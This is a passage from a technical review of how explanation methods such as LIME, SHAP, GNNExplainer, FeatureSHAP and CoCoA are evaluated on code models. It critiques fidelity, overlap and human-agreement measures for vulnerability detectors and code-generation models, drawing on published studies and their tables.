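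| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ideal | – | 0.86 | – | 0.28 |

On SARD, removing the tokens LIME selected changed SySeVR's output a great deal, but those tokens covered the fixing lines only slightly better than random tokens did. DeepLIFT had half LIME's fidelity and slightly better coverage. On BigVul's real-world code, LIME covered no more of the fixing lines than random tokens did. On SARD's triggering lines, LIME's coverage was nearly twice that of random tokens but less than half the ideal.

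Results for detectors that use program graphs were just as uneven. GradCAM, a gradient method from image recognition, covered about 80% of the triggering lines for the detector DeepWukong. The other four graph explainers mostly did worse than random. For the detector IVDetect, GNNExplainer had a fidelity of 74% to 92% on SARD but covered 7% to 64% of the triggering lines.

One of the real flaws was in the download tool curl, where a function subtracted one too few from a length. The fix changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. ReVeal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five graph explainers marked that line, and the lines they did mark differed from one explainer to another.

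Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, because edits to code irrelevant to the vulnerability can change a detector's prediction. Fidelity has other serious problems, but this isn't a reason to reject it, because a faithful explanation should highlight the irrelevant code if the detector relies on it. The resulting high fidelity and low coverage of the vulnerable lines would both be correct.

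### Checking highlighted lines with crashes

The lines recorded as vulnerable may be wrong. In real-world datasets, researchers usually infer them from the fix, which may include unrelated changes. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study that found errors in 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in such datasets.

*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) used crashes instead of these records. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it crash, and a directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring the program closer to chosen lines. The researchers aimed a directed fuzzer at the ten highest-ranked lines of each flagged function in old versions of three libraries, which process XML, Flash and GIF files. They then reproduced the crashes in a debugger to see which of those lines the program had executed before crashing.

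| Source of the highlighted lines | Lines executed before a crash | Average time from line to crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and PGExplainer is a relative of GNNExplainer. VulDeeLocator is a detector that, like LineVul, ranks lines itself. The random lines came from functions known to contain bugs, so they are a hard baseline to beat. GNNExplainer did almost twice as well as random selection, but more than four fifths of the lines it selected played no part in a crash. Most of the other methods did only slightly better than random.

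The highlighted lines also helped the fuzzer find known flaws faster. With targets from SmoothGrad, it reproduced one crash in 15 minutes, while an ordinary fuzzer without targets took 39 minutes. Some of this gain may come from aiming at the right function, since the comparison did not include random lines as targets.

A crash is solid evidence that something is wrong, but fuzzing finds only flaws that cause crashes and that the fuzzer can reach in the time allowed, as Ganz and colleagues acknowledge. A crash also doesn't always show where the mistake is. Their main example, from the library Libxml2, joins two strings. If the existing string is too long, a counter on line 6 overflows and the length becomes negative. Line 26 then reserves too little memory, and the program crashes on line 31 when it copies the text. The developers' patch inserts a check after line 23, although they could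 instead have changed the type of the counter's result. The cause, the crash and the repair are in different places, so how well an explanation overlaps with the vulnerable lines depends on which of these places someone has recorded as vulnerable.

In the same example, SmoothGrad highlighted lines 6 and 8 as the basis for ReVeal's alert, while GNNExplainer highlighted line 26, which is closer to the crash. ReVeal stopped flagging the code when Ganz and colleagues removed lines 6 and 8, but still flagged it when they removed line 26. This suggests that SmoothGrad's explanation was more faithful to what ReVeal used, even though GNNExplainer's better matched the location of the crash.

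The deletions don't show what ReVeal used those lines for. Without the counter on line 6, the overflow can't happen, so a detector that had detected the flaw should change its prediction, but so would one that had only matched the text of the loop.

Ganz and colleagues think that deletion tests give misleading results in such cases. They draw an analogy to an image classifier that tells boats from cars by looking for water. Removing the water would lower the classifier's accuracy, so an explanation that highlighted the water would do well on a deletion test, even though water isn't what makes something a boat. Their objection is fair if the goal is to find boats, but the explanation is correct about how the classifier works, and it reveals that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

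### Detection Alignment

The overlap measures so far require a choice of how many lines count as highlighted. In October 2025, Pintore and colleagues proposed Detection Alignment, which uses the scores of all lines. They rescale each line's score r_l to lie between 0 and 1, set g_l to 1 for vulnerable lines and 0 for the rest, and calculate

DA = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)

Both sums run over all lines of the function. The result is 1 if the vulnerable lines score 1 and all others score 0. The final figure is the average over all vulnerable functions, with 0 for any that the detector misses.

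Their worked example is the function from the first section, where the recorded flaw is a call to `strcpy` but the heatmap gave more weight to `memcpy` and other lines. The numerator is the `strcpy` line's score, 0.3538. The denominator is 8.3921, the sum of 1 for the vulnerable line and 7.3921 for all the others. The alignment is therefore 0.3538 / 8.3921 = 0.042.

Even a much better explanation would have had a low alignment. If the `strcpy` line had received the maximum score of 1 and the other scores had stayed the same, the flaw would have been at the top of the ranking, but the alignment would have been only 1 / 8.3921 = 0.119. Spreading scores over many lines lowers the alignment, wherever the highest scores are.

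Pintore and colleagues report no random baseline, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If every line in a function scores 1, the alignment equals the share of lines that are vulnerable. For a 20-line function with one vulnerable line, the alignment is 0.05, and random scores between 0 and 1 give about the same on average. An alignment of 0.1 could therefore be twice the chance level in one dataset and no better than chance in another, depending on the share of vulnerable lines.

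Pintore and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. CodeT5, a transformer for code, reached an F1 score of 0.93 when trained on BigVul, but the alignment between its explanations and the vulnerable lines was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the explanation method. LineVul reached an F1 score of 0.91, with an alignment of 0.09 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct alerts are due to lines that aren't vulnerable. The figures are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it, because there is no baseline to compare them with.

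The results for other training data suggest further problems with the measure. CodeT5 trained on Devign, another vulnerability dataset, had an F1 score of 0.10. About 5% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would get the same score. Yet the Devign-trained model's alignment was between 0.09 and 0.14, higher than the good CodeT5 model's with three of the four explanation methods. Alignment uses only vulnerable functions, so false alarms don't affect it, but each miss counts as 0. A detector can therefore improve its alignment just by flagging more code.

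The detectors' limit on input length also lowers the figures, because no explanation method can score a vulnerable line beyond that limit.

Better baselines would make alignment more informative about plausibility. One could shuffle each function's line scores many times, recalculate the alignment each time and report how far the real value exceeds the shuffled average. Shuffling keeps the spread of the scores and the number of vulnerable lines the same, so any difference would come from where the high scores are. This comparison still wouldn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

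### What low overlap can mean

An explanation reports what a detector relied on, and the detector may or may not have relied on the flaw. Overlap depends on both.

| The verdict relies on | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | High overlap | Usually low overlap |
| Something else | Low overlap | Low overlap, or high by luck |

Low overlap between an explanation and the vulnerable lines can mean that the explanation is unfaithful, that the detector uses a shortcut, or both. High overlap is also ambiguous, because an unfaithful explanation may highlight a dangerous-looking call that the detector ignored.

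A larger dataset doesn't help determine whether the detector ignores the flaw or the explainer misses it. If an explainer highlights the flaw in 20% of functions, the detector may rely on the flaw only in those functions and the explainer may be accurate, or the detector may rely on it in every function and the explainer may usually miss it.

Using several explainers helps only a little. When they disagree, as on the curl function, at least some are probably wrong, though two methods can also highlight different parts of the same evidence. Explainers that agree may share a bias, such as favouring long lines if they all add up token scores. Pintore and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch might come from the explanation method and suggest using separate tests of explanations to choose a good method. Cheng and colleagues say that both the detectors and the explainers may be responsible for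 the poor coverage they found, but do not resolve the question.

### Edits that separate the two causes

Editing the code can show what a detector relies on without a heatmap. If the detector still predicts "vulnerable" after an edit removes the flaw, the flaw wasn't necessary for that prediction, so low overlap between the explanation and the vulnerable lines doesn't prove that the explanation is bad. If the prediction changes whenever the flaw is removed but stays the same when anything else is edited, an explanation that leaves out the flaw is wrong.

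Cheng and colleagues masked 100 random sets of one to three tokens or graph nodes in each correctly flagged function. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the edits that changed the verdict touched neither the triggering lines nor the fixing lines. So all seven detectors sometimes depended on code outside those lines.

The percentages are harder to interpret because random edits mostly hit irrelevant code. If a tenth of a function is related to the flaw, a random set of one to three tokens misses that part 73% to 90% of the time. A detector equally sensitive to every token would produce similar figures. Some of the edits may also have changed the flaw indirectly, for instance by masking a condition that guards it. Masked code also differs from the code the detectors were trained on.

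A more specific edit avoids these problems. DeepWukong replaces variable names with numbered placeholders such as `VAR1`, and an error in preparing the data had given the same variables different numbers in a vulnerable function and its fixed version. DeepWukong classified both correctly, but it got both wrong when Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering, which has no effect on what the code does. A faithful explanation for this pair would have to give weight to the placeholders, so it could overlap little with the flaw and still reflect what the model relies on.

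Das and colleagues, whose January 2025 framework separates code features that cause a vulnerability from those that only correlate with it, found a similar dependence on names. When they replaced identifiers with neutral ones, LineVul's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) fell by 68 percentage points, while the share of vulnerable functions it caught barely changed. Changing the code's formatting lowered precision by less than one point. LineVul apparently used names to recognise safe code. This is plausible for a detector trained on SARD, where the vulnerable examples that Cheng and colleagues print include a function called `bad`.

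### Hand-patched functions

Removing the flaw tests more directly whether a detector relies on it. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged functions for each of six kinds of weakness in SARD and repaired them by hand in ways that differ from SARD's own fixes. They used only tokens that already occurred in the dataset, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the results. The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the hand-patched functions as safe. Their accuracy on the original fixes was 55 to 87 percentage points higher.

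This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise SARD's usual repairs rather than the absence of a flaw. In the 50-byte buffer example, SARD's fix enlarges the buffer to 100 bytes. One of the hand-made repairs instead copies only 50 bytes, which is just as safe.

As printed, the other repair in that example contains a mistake. It shrinks the destination buffer to 50 bytes but keeps a later line that writes to position 99. The repaired function therefore still writes outside the buffer, and a detector that flags it is right. If other hand-made repairs contain similar mistakes, the detectors' true accuracy is higher than reported. However, a great many repairs would need such mistakes to explain a drop of 55 points or more for every detector.

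A detector that still reports a vulnerability after the flaw is repaired may also have relied on the flaw in its original prediction. The flaw and another cue may each have been enough to trigger the warning, as with the crude detector that warns about either `strcpy` or a fixed-size buffer. Testing this requires removing the other cue first and then repairing the flaw.

### Changing the detector instead of the code

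Cheng and colleagues also retrained four detectors to change what they could learn. The training data paired each vulnerable function with a fixed version that had the same number of lines, so the two differed mainly in the lines that made the fix. They then used the same explainers on three of the detectors, before and after retraining, to explain their verdicts on the same kinds of test function.

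For ReVeal, the share of the fixing lines in GradCAM's top seven rose from 40% to 68%, although the detector's accuracy changed little. GradCAM was the same, so the increase must come from the detector, and at least part of the earlier mismatch probably did too. GNNExplainer's coverage only went from 57% to 56%, so it may have missed a real change in what the detector used. GradCAM's fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.21, so a researcher who used only that score would have concluded that its explanations had got worse.

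TokenLSTM, a simple detector that reads functions as sequences of tokens, seems to have responded both to the fixing lines and to code elsewhere. Before retraining, masking all the fixing lines lowered its probability of "vulnerable" by 0.53 on average. The explainers' top seven tokens covered only 18% to 23% of those lines, yet altering these tokens lowered the probability by 0.53 to 0.76. An explanation limited to seven tokens could therefore leave out much of the fixing lines and still correctly identify other code that the detector relied on.

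### Combining edits that keep and remove the flaw

Some detectors change their verdict after almost any edit, so a changed verdict is hard to interpret without a comparison. Das and colleagues provide one with edits that either kept or removed each kind of flaw. A detector that recognises the flaw should score high in both columns.

| Detector and flaw | Verdict kept when the flaw stays | Verdict changed when the flaw goes |
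|---|---|---|
| LineVul, copying too much into a buffer | 100% | 0% |
| DeepWukong, copy sized to fit the source buffer | 99% | 48% |
| DeepDFA, buffer one element too small | 98% | 49% |
| SySeVR, memory freed twice | 64% | 92% |

The first row gives LineVul's result for all the buffer overflows that Das and colleagues tested. LineVul's verdicts never depended on the edits to the buffer sizes, so a faithful explanation had no reason to mark those sizes. Low overlap with the vulnerable lines would then indicate a weakness in the detector. DeepWukong's verdict did depend on the flaw in the code in about half the cases, and in those cases an explanation that left out the buffer sizes would miss something the detector used.

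SySeVR has the best result in the last column, 92%, but it also changed its verdict after 36% of the edits that left the flaw in place, so some of its correct changes may be reactions to any alteration of the code. For functions that read input through unsafe calls, DeepWukong and SySeVR changed their verdict every time the flaw was removed. Das and colleagues had no flaw-preserving edits for these functions, so a general sensitivity to edits could explain the perfect scores.

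LineVul's heatmap for the function that opens a file came from a detector trained on BigVul. These tests used detectors trained on SARD, so they don't show whether that heatmap was right. *UntrustVul* gives some indirect evidence about BigVul-trained models. It inserted lines that its filter had marked as irrelevant into the training code, where they never run, and trained three models to ignore them. The F1 score of one of these models, UniXcoder, rose from 0.28 to 0.38 on PrimeVul and from 0.14 to 0.59 on SARD. If the models had never relied on such lines, this training should have made little difference. But an earlier method that targets only variable names and function calls raised the SARD score to 0.56, so most of that gain doesn't depend on having picked the right lines.

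Two edits to the function itself would be more informative. One would replace the call on line 7 with code that refuses to follow links, and the other would shorten the error message on lines 4 and 5. If LineVul still classified the function as vulnerable after the first edit but not after the second, the heatmap would have correctly emphasised the error message, and LineVul's original classification would have been correct for a bad reason. If only the first edit changed the classification, LineVul would have relied on the flaw, and the heatmap would have highlighted the wrong lines.

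## Explanations of models that write or summarise code

A vulnerability detector gives one answer per function, and some datasets record the lines that answer should depend on. A model that writes a function generates hundreds of tokens, and no dataset records which words of the prompt should have led to each one. Researchers have therefore had to decide how to score a whole sequence, and they have often judged the scores by comparing them with what programmers pay attention to.

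### Scores for every generated token

Suppose a programmer gives a model a comment and an unfinished line:

```
# the largest score, as text
label = str(
```

The model completes the line with `max(scores))`, which we count as five tokens. If the comment specified the smallest score, the model would write `min` and keep the brackets. If the line stopped after the equals sign, the model would still write `max` but leave out the final bracket, which closes `str(`. So the function name and the final bracket depend on different parts of the prompt.

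The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each number is how much a token's probability falls when one part of the prompt is removed and everything the model wrote before that token is kept.

| Generated token | Without "largest" | Without "score" | Without `str(` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max` | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `scores` | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
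| Total | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

A tool that shades the prompt once for the whole output shows only the last row. In that row, `str(` ranks first, which doesn't help a programmer who wonders why the model wrote `max`. Longer programs contain many brackets and commas, so the parts of a prompt that affect punctuation could easily outrank the parts that determine what the program does.

Log probabilities are a more principled way to combine tokens, because they add up to the log probability of the whole output:

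log p(Y | X) = Σ log p(y_t | X, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here X is the prompt, Y is the output and y_t is the t-th token of Y. A single token can dominate this sum. A token whose probability falls from 50% to one in a million contributes 13.1, while a fall from 90% to 10% contributes only 2.2.

The fourth row of the table is all zeros because that bracket closes one the model wrote. To cover such cases, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, define the explanation of an output token as a list of scores, one for each input token and each earlier output token. In their example, a model revising a Java method writes the name `setTitle`. The highest scores go to `setTitle` and `title` in the original method and to `void` in the model's own output.

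*Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that kept repeating three lines of code. The scores were high for the lines it had just written but not for the important words in the task description.

Keeping the earlier tokens in place hides indirect effects. Without the word "largest", the model might have written `scores[0])`, with no opening round bracket. The table still gives "largest" a 0 for that bracket, because `max` is already there when the model chooses the next token. Letting the model write a new completion for each altered prompt captures indirect effects, but the tokens of the two outputs no longer line up. The researcher then has to compare whole outputs and can't give each token its own scores.

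### Words that programmers mark

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) expands the preprint into a comparison of six models on 1,138 short Python tasks. Two programmers marked the words they considered important for solving each task, on average 7 out of about 30. A third programmer independently marked 164 of the tasks and largely agreed with them.

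The researchers then scored the task descriptions with twelve methods. Six added up attention weights in different ways, four used gradients and one was SHAP. The last replaced each word with a likely alternative predicted by the text model BERT, generated a new program with the code model and measured how much the program's text changed. Only SHAP and word replacement could be used on GPT-4, because its internals are not public.

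The table compares five of the methods, with results averaged over the other five models. Alpha measures agreement between two sets of marks, and is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The gradient and attention methods in the table added up their scores while the model was writing.

| Method | F1, top 5 tokens | F1, top 10 tokens | Alpha, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
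| Word replacement | 46% | 51% | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 38% | 48% | 0.31 |
| Attention, last layer | 31% | 47% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 31% | 42% | 0.18 |
| Attention, first layer | 27% | 43% | 0.21 |

Kou and colleagues' results are too inconsistent to support their conclusion that the models do not reason about programming tasks as programmers do. For GPT-J, the top-five alpha was −0.21 with one attention method and 0.26 with word replacement. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the methods.

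SHAP's scores look especially uninformative. For each of the five models in the table, programmers had marked about a third of SHAP's top five tokens, and the share was about the same for the top ten and the top twenty. Its highest-ranked tokens therefore matched the programmers' choices no better than its lower-ranked ones. This is probably because the researchers gave SHAP only 50 altered prompts per task, which leaves a lot of random error.

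Higher agreement with programmers did not indicate a more capable model either. With word replacement, the top-ten alpha was 0.28 for CodeParrot, which solved 4% of the tasks on its first attempt, and 0.17 for GPT-4, which solved 67%. The preprint had also found no significant correlation between accuracy and agreement, but with only five models, a correlation would have to be nearly perfect to be significant.

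The marked words record what a programmer needs to solve the task, so agreement with them measures plausibility. But this measure disagrees with users' ratings. In a separate study, 22 students saw eight tasks with the top ten tokens highlighted by three methods, and rated how well the highlighting matched their own attention. SHAP averaged 5.1 out of 7, gradient times input 4.6 and an attention method 3.6. For the model in that study, however, gradient times input matched the marked words better than SHAP. In the preprint, which used only 164 tasks and different measures, SHAP matched them best.

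Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs and reported that attention patterns could explain 57 (27%) of the errors. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. The model CodeGen wrote a function that required at least one "b", and none of the highlighted tokens came from the phrase "followed by zero or more".

But in 25 of the 57 cases, the scores did highlight the right word. Asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen gave "bell" a high score but computed a factorial. These scores may be faithful, but they don't explain the mistake. That leaves 32 errors, or 15%, in which the model seemed to overlook something. The researchers did not check how often the highlighting had similar gaps when the program was correct, so the gaps may not have caused these errors.

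### Where programmers look

When asked to mark words, people may choose the ones they think they ought to use, whereas an eye tracker records where they actually look. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote a summary of each. Six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarised the same 68 methods. SHAP scored every pair of input and output tokens, and the researchers summed each input token's absolute scores across the summary.

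They then compared the SHAP scores with how often and how long programmers had looked at each part of the code. For any one model, the correlation was statistically significant in at most 22% of the methods, but the scores of any two models correlated significantly with each other in 85% of the methods. A model's summaries were also no better when its scores were closer to the programmers' gaze.

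When the correlation between a model and the programmers was significant, it was usually around 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between. Li and colleagues infer that the relationship varies a lot from method to method. Values in between are rare partly because small correlations can't be significant in short methods. With 16 tokens, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant. Still, chance alone would produce significant correlations in only about 5% of methods, so a figure as high as 22% suggests that people and models agree on some methods and differ systematically on others.

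Li and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the overall result. SHAP may be a poor measure of what models focus on, or models may process code differently from people. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what people use. Long fixations indicate mental effort, so a programmer may stare at a confusing expression that contributes nothing to the summary. The strong agreement between models doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could come from the models being similar or from a bias that SHAP has with all of them.

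In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) found more agreement between models and developers, but on a different task and with attention weights. They recorded 25 developers in 92 sessions answering questions about code, such as what might happen if a certain function call were missing. Three models answered the same questions. The correlation between attention weights and the time developers spent looking at each character was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which had trained mainly on ordinary text.

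Follow-up attention predicts where a developer will look next. In each layer, it records how much attention each token receives from later tokens. It links two tokens if the attention one receives in a layer resembles the attention the other receives in the next layer, then adds up the links over all layers. The method is based on the idea that a model's attention shifts between tokens from layer to layer much as a reader's eyes move around the code.

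For each starting point, the researchers compared the three lines the method ranked highest with the three lines a developer was most likely to turn to. The two lists overlapped by 47%, compared with 42.3% when another developer's session served as the prediction. (The paper's abstract describes the 47% as accuracy in predicting the next line.) By rank correlation, however, developers predicted one another better than the method did, at 0.56 compared with 0.49.

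These results are promising for a tool that suggests which line to read next, but they provide little evidence about why a model gave its answer. Only 39% of CodeGen's answers were at least partly correct. The method also worked best with the earliest layers, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the tokens' embeddings alone might contain much of the useful information. If so, the method mainly detects similarities between pieces of code that are present before the model has done much processing.

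### Scores in revised and translated programs

Liu and colleagues judged explanations without asking people. They trained models to revise, repair, translate and write code, and explained three of them with a version of SHAP that uses gradients to estimate each token's score. Identifiers and keywords had higher average scores than operators and separators such as brackets. The researchers conclude that the models recognise grammar and structure. But a high score for a keyword doesn't show what the model uses it for, as with the `if` in the upload function.

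Identifiers may score highly simply because revised programs repeat most of the names in the original. In the revision and repair tasks, the model CodeT5+ returned its input unchanged in 10% to 35% of cases. An explanation that links each name in the output to the same name in the input may be faithful in those cases, but it does not explain how the model revises code.

To check the scores, the researchers removed tokens and counted how often CodeT5+ still produced exactly the expected program. On one set of code revisions, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 9.2% when they removed the lowest-scoring token, and to 3% when they removed the lowest five. Removing five random tokens or the five highest-scoring ones brought it close to zero. So the scores contain some information about which tokens matter.

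Liu and colleagues also take the drop in performance when one low-scoring token is removed as a sign that the models are fragile. That doesn't follow, because the expected program often contains the missing token. If the token is a variable name that occurs only once, a person couldn't restore it either.

Memorised examples further complicate these explanations. In the six smaller code-review datasets, over 20% of the test inputs also occur in the training data. CodeT5+'s accuracy at translating C# into Java fell from 70.6% to 53.1% when test examples that closely resembled training examples were removed. If a model has memorised an answer, a few distinctive tokens may trigger it. A faithful explanation would then highlight those tokens, even if they are irrelevant to the translation.

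### CodeQ and categories of code

Scores for single tokens don't show whether a model has general patterns, such as relying on punctuation. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* presents CodeQ, a method that looks for such patterns across thousands of outputs. For each generated token, CodeQ searches for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to predict that token. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the token that raises the prediction's probability the most. In one example, the set for `else` contains `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context`, `=` and "Python".

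CodeQ then replaces each token with a category, such as loops, punctuation or nouns, and counts how often each category helps predict another. The resulting table of categories can summarise one program or a whole dataset.

The search begins with isolated tokens, which would be very unfamiliar input for an ordinary model, so the researchers first trained codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model, on code with random tokens missing. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar input, but the explanations then describe the retrained model, which may not rely on the same tokens as the original. The researchers call the explanations faithful by design because the chosen tokens are sufficient for the prediction, but as with SIVAND's shortened programs, these may not be the tokens the model needed in the full context.

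The paper's main finding is that the model prefers shallow syntax to program logic, but the raw counts behind it don't show a preference. In prompts made of code, punctuation appeared in the chosen sets about 36,600 times per run, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. Code contains far more commas and brackets than loops, so showing a preference would require dividing each count by how often the category occurs in the prompts. The paper's probabilities suggest the opposite preference, since the median is 0.092 for loops and 0.058 for punctuation.

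The paper's second argument is that grouping tokens into categories lowered entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread, from 18–21 bits to about 10. It presents this drop as evidence that the categories capture real patterns of reasoning. But merging items can never raise entropy, and even random categories would normally lower it, so a fair comparison would use random categories of the same sizes. The figure of 10 bits is also puzzling, because the paper's results list 30 categories, and a distribution over 30 categories can have an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

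The researchers also asked 37 people to mark the tokens they thought were responsible for parts of ten outputs, eight of which were wrong. They measured each person's overlap with CodeQ as the number of tokens both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. The overlap averaged 0.306 for generated tests and only 0.074 for code completion. If a person picks 5 tokens and CodeQ picks 10, with one in common, the overlap is 0.07.

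The paper interprets the low overlap as a gap between human and model reasoning. But participants could only guess what the model had used, so CodeQ may have identified the right tokens when they did not. CodeQ may instead have picked the wrong tokens, and the study did not compare it with any other explanation method.

### FeatureSHAP and parts of a prompt

FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues introduced in December 2025, groups the tokens before scoring them. It works in four steps:

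1. Split the input into meaningful parts. For a written task, a language model divides the text into phrases without changing a word. For code, a parser separates the method's header and its top-level statements.
2. Remove different combinations of parts and have the model produce a new output for each.
3. Measure how similar each new output is to the original.
4. Calculate each part's Shapley value from these similarities, and present the results as shares that add up to 1.

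FeatureSHAP scores larger parts of the input instead of single tokens, so it has far fewer combinations to test. The journal version, published in August 2026, adds a comparison with methods that score single tokens. Vitale and colleagues report that FeatureSHAP was substantially faster and cheaper than these methods, took only a few seconds per explanation and gave irrelevant parts lower scores.

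Because the model writes a new output each time, FeatureSHAP includes indirect effects. But it gives each part of the prompt a single score for the entire output, so it couldn't distinguish effects on `max` from effects on the final bracket in the example above.

The scores also depend on how similarity is measured. For code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which compares short runs of tokens, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. Suppose removing one phrase from a prompt makes the model leave out `not` in the upload function. The new function saves everything except `.png` files, but it differs from the original by only one token in 30, so CodeBLEU would probably rate them as very similar. The phrase would get a low score even though removing it lets dangerous files onto the server. Another phrase might score higher even if removing it only made the model choose different variable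 names. FeatureSHAP allows other measures of similarity, so a measure for this case could run both functions on the same files and compare what they save.

Vitale and colleagues point out that a low score for a requirement can mean either that the model ignored the requirement or that it would have met it anyway. A developer has to check the code to find out which.

### The survey of 37 practitioners

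Vitale and colleagues recruited engineers, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty from their own academic network. Each participant received six examples from GPT-4.1-nano, three of generated code and three of summaries, with each part of the input shaded according to its FeatureSHAP score.

To assess faithfulness, the researchers asked participants how much they agreed that the most intensely highlighted parts mattered most to the model's output. They also asked whether the highlighting helped participants understand the output, check it against the input, and decide whether to accept, modify or reject it.

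Participants could answer the second group of questions from their own experience, but not the first. They had the input, the output and the scores, but could not see what the model would have written from a different input. In one example, the model summarised a Python method as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to complete. The method's header, which contains the name `create_instance`, had a score of 46%. The score looks right because the summary uses the same words, but the model might have written the same summary from the statements in the body alone. Only running the model without the header could show that.

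High ratings would therefore show that the scores are plausible, meaning that they match what practitioners expect. The questions may also have encouraged agreement, since participants rated only FeatureSHAP's own scores. The researchers could have shuffled the scores among the parts in some examples to check whether participants noticed.

A modified survey could test faithfulness. Participants would use the scores to predict how the output changes when one part of the input is removed or reworded, and the researchers would then run the model on the changed input. If participants predicted better with the real scores than with shuffled scores or none, the scores would contain accurate information about the model. The rewordings should include some that FeatureSHAP did not use to calculate the scores.

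### What users want to know

The 22 students in the code-generation study wanted more than highlighting. After seeing the explanations, 14 of them still did not trust the model. Some wanted to know which words of the prompt had produced which parts of the code. One asked for the reasons behind the code, such as the reference code the model had drawn on.

Participants in the study of CodeQ valued its broad categories, and several found explanations of single tokens too detailed. Of the 37 participants, 84% thought CodeQ would be useful for interpreting a model's output and 56% for debugging a model. Only 52% found its diagrams for code completion easy to read.

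These requests are compatible, because the students wanted more detail about the output, while the CodeQ participants wanted larger units. A tool could meet both by letting the user select a piece of generated code, such as one condition, and then scoring whole phrases of the prompt for that piece alone. In the example at the start of this section, a user who selected `max` would see the first row of the table instead of the total.

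Models can also write out their reasons, which comes closest to what the student asked for, but the evidence from code gives little assurance that these reasons match what a model relies on. A model explaining its own code could guess what looks relevant, as GPT-5-mini did for other models in the 2025 tests of FeatureSHAP, and still produce a convincing account. Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on vulnerability detection give more direct evidence. Their models flagged fixed functions almost as often as vulnerable ones, even after writing out their reasoning. So even when the reasoning correctly describes a flaw, the model would often have given the same verdict if the flaw had been fixed. One can test a written reason by changing what it mentions and seeing whether the output changes. If a model's stated reason for adding a file check is that the prompt asked for `.png` files, removing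 that request should make the model drop or change the check.

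## Explanations from internal concepts and from models trained to explain themselves

Version D of the upload function rejects files with the wrong ending without using an `if`, while versions B and E contain an `if` but save such files anyway. Whether a bad file can reach `save` depends on several lines together, not on any single token. A model that relied on this would have to work it out and represent it in its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in the activations instead of scoring tokens. To explain a prediction this way, they have to find a concept, describe it correctly and show that the model uses it.

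### Clusters of token vectors

A heatmap that shades `<` doesn't show whether the model treats it as a comparison, as part of a type such as `List<String>`, or as the start of a block of PHP code. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* presented CoCoA, a method for telling such uses apart, in October 2025. CoCoA runs 30,000 programs through a model and records each token's vector at each layer. The K-means algorithm then sorts each layer's vectors into 350 clusters of nearby vectors. One cluster contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, which are all mathematical functions.

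The clusters have no names at first. CoCoA compares them with a parser's categories and counts a cluster as aligned if at least 90% of its tokens belong to one category. For CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters passed. This result is less impressive because a cluster containing only identifiers also passes, and the aligned clusters covered only half of the parser's categories. A language model then describes what the tokens do. When early prompts left out the surrounding code, the model labelled a `<` from a type constraint "Opening Bracket". With better prompts, one expert judged 95.8% of the labels acceptable.

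To explain a prediction, CoCoA uses integrated gradients to select the highest-scoring tokens, which together account for up to half of the total score. A small classifier assigns each selected token's vector to a cluster, and a language model writes an explanation from the result. The link between a concept and a prediction therefore comes entirely from integrated gradients. If they select the wrong token, CoCoA only gives a richer description of it. The experiments do not test whether altering a concept changes the prediction.

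Three researchers judged the explanations for a model that recognises programming languages. The top token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in another 37.0%. But they judged whether the cluster helped a person recognise the language, so their answers measure plausibility. For a second task, detecting compilation errors, the attribution scores were too unstable to be very useful.

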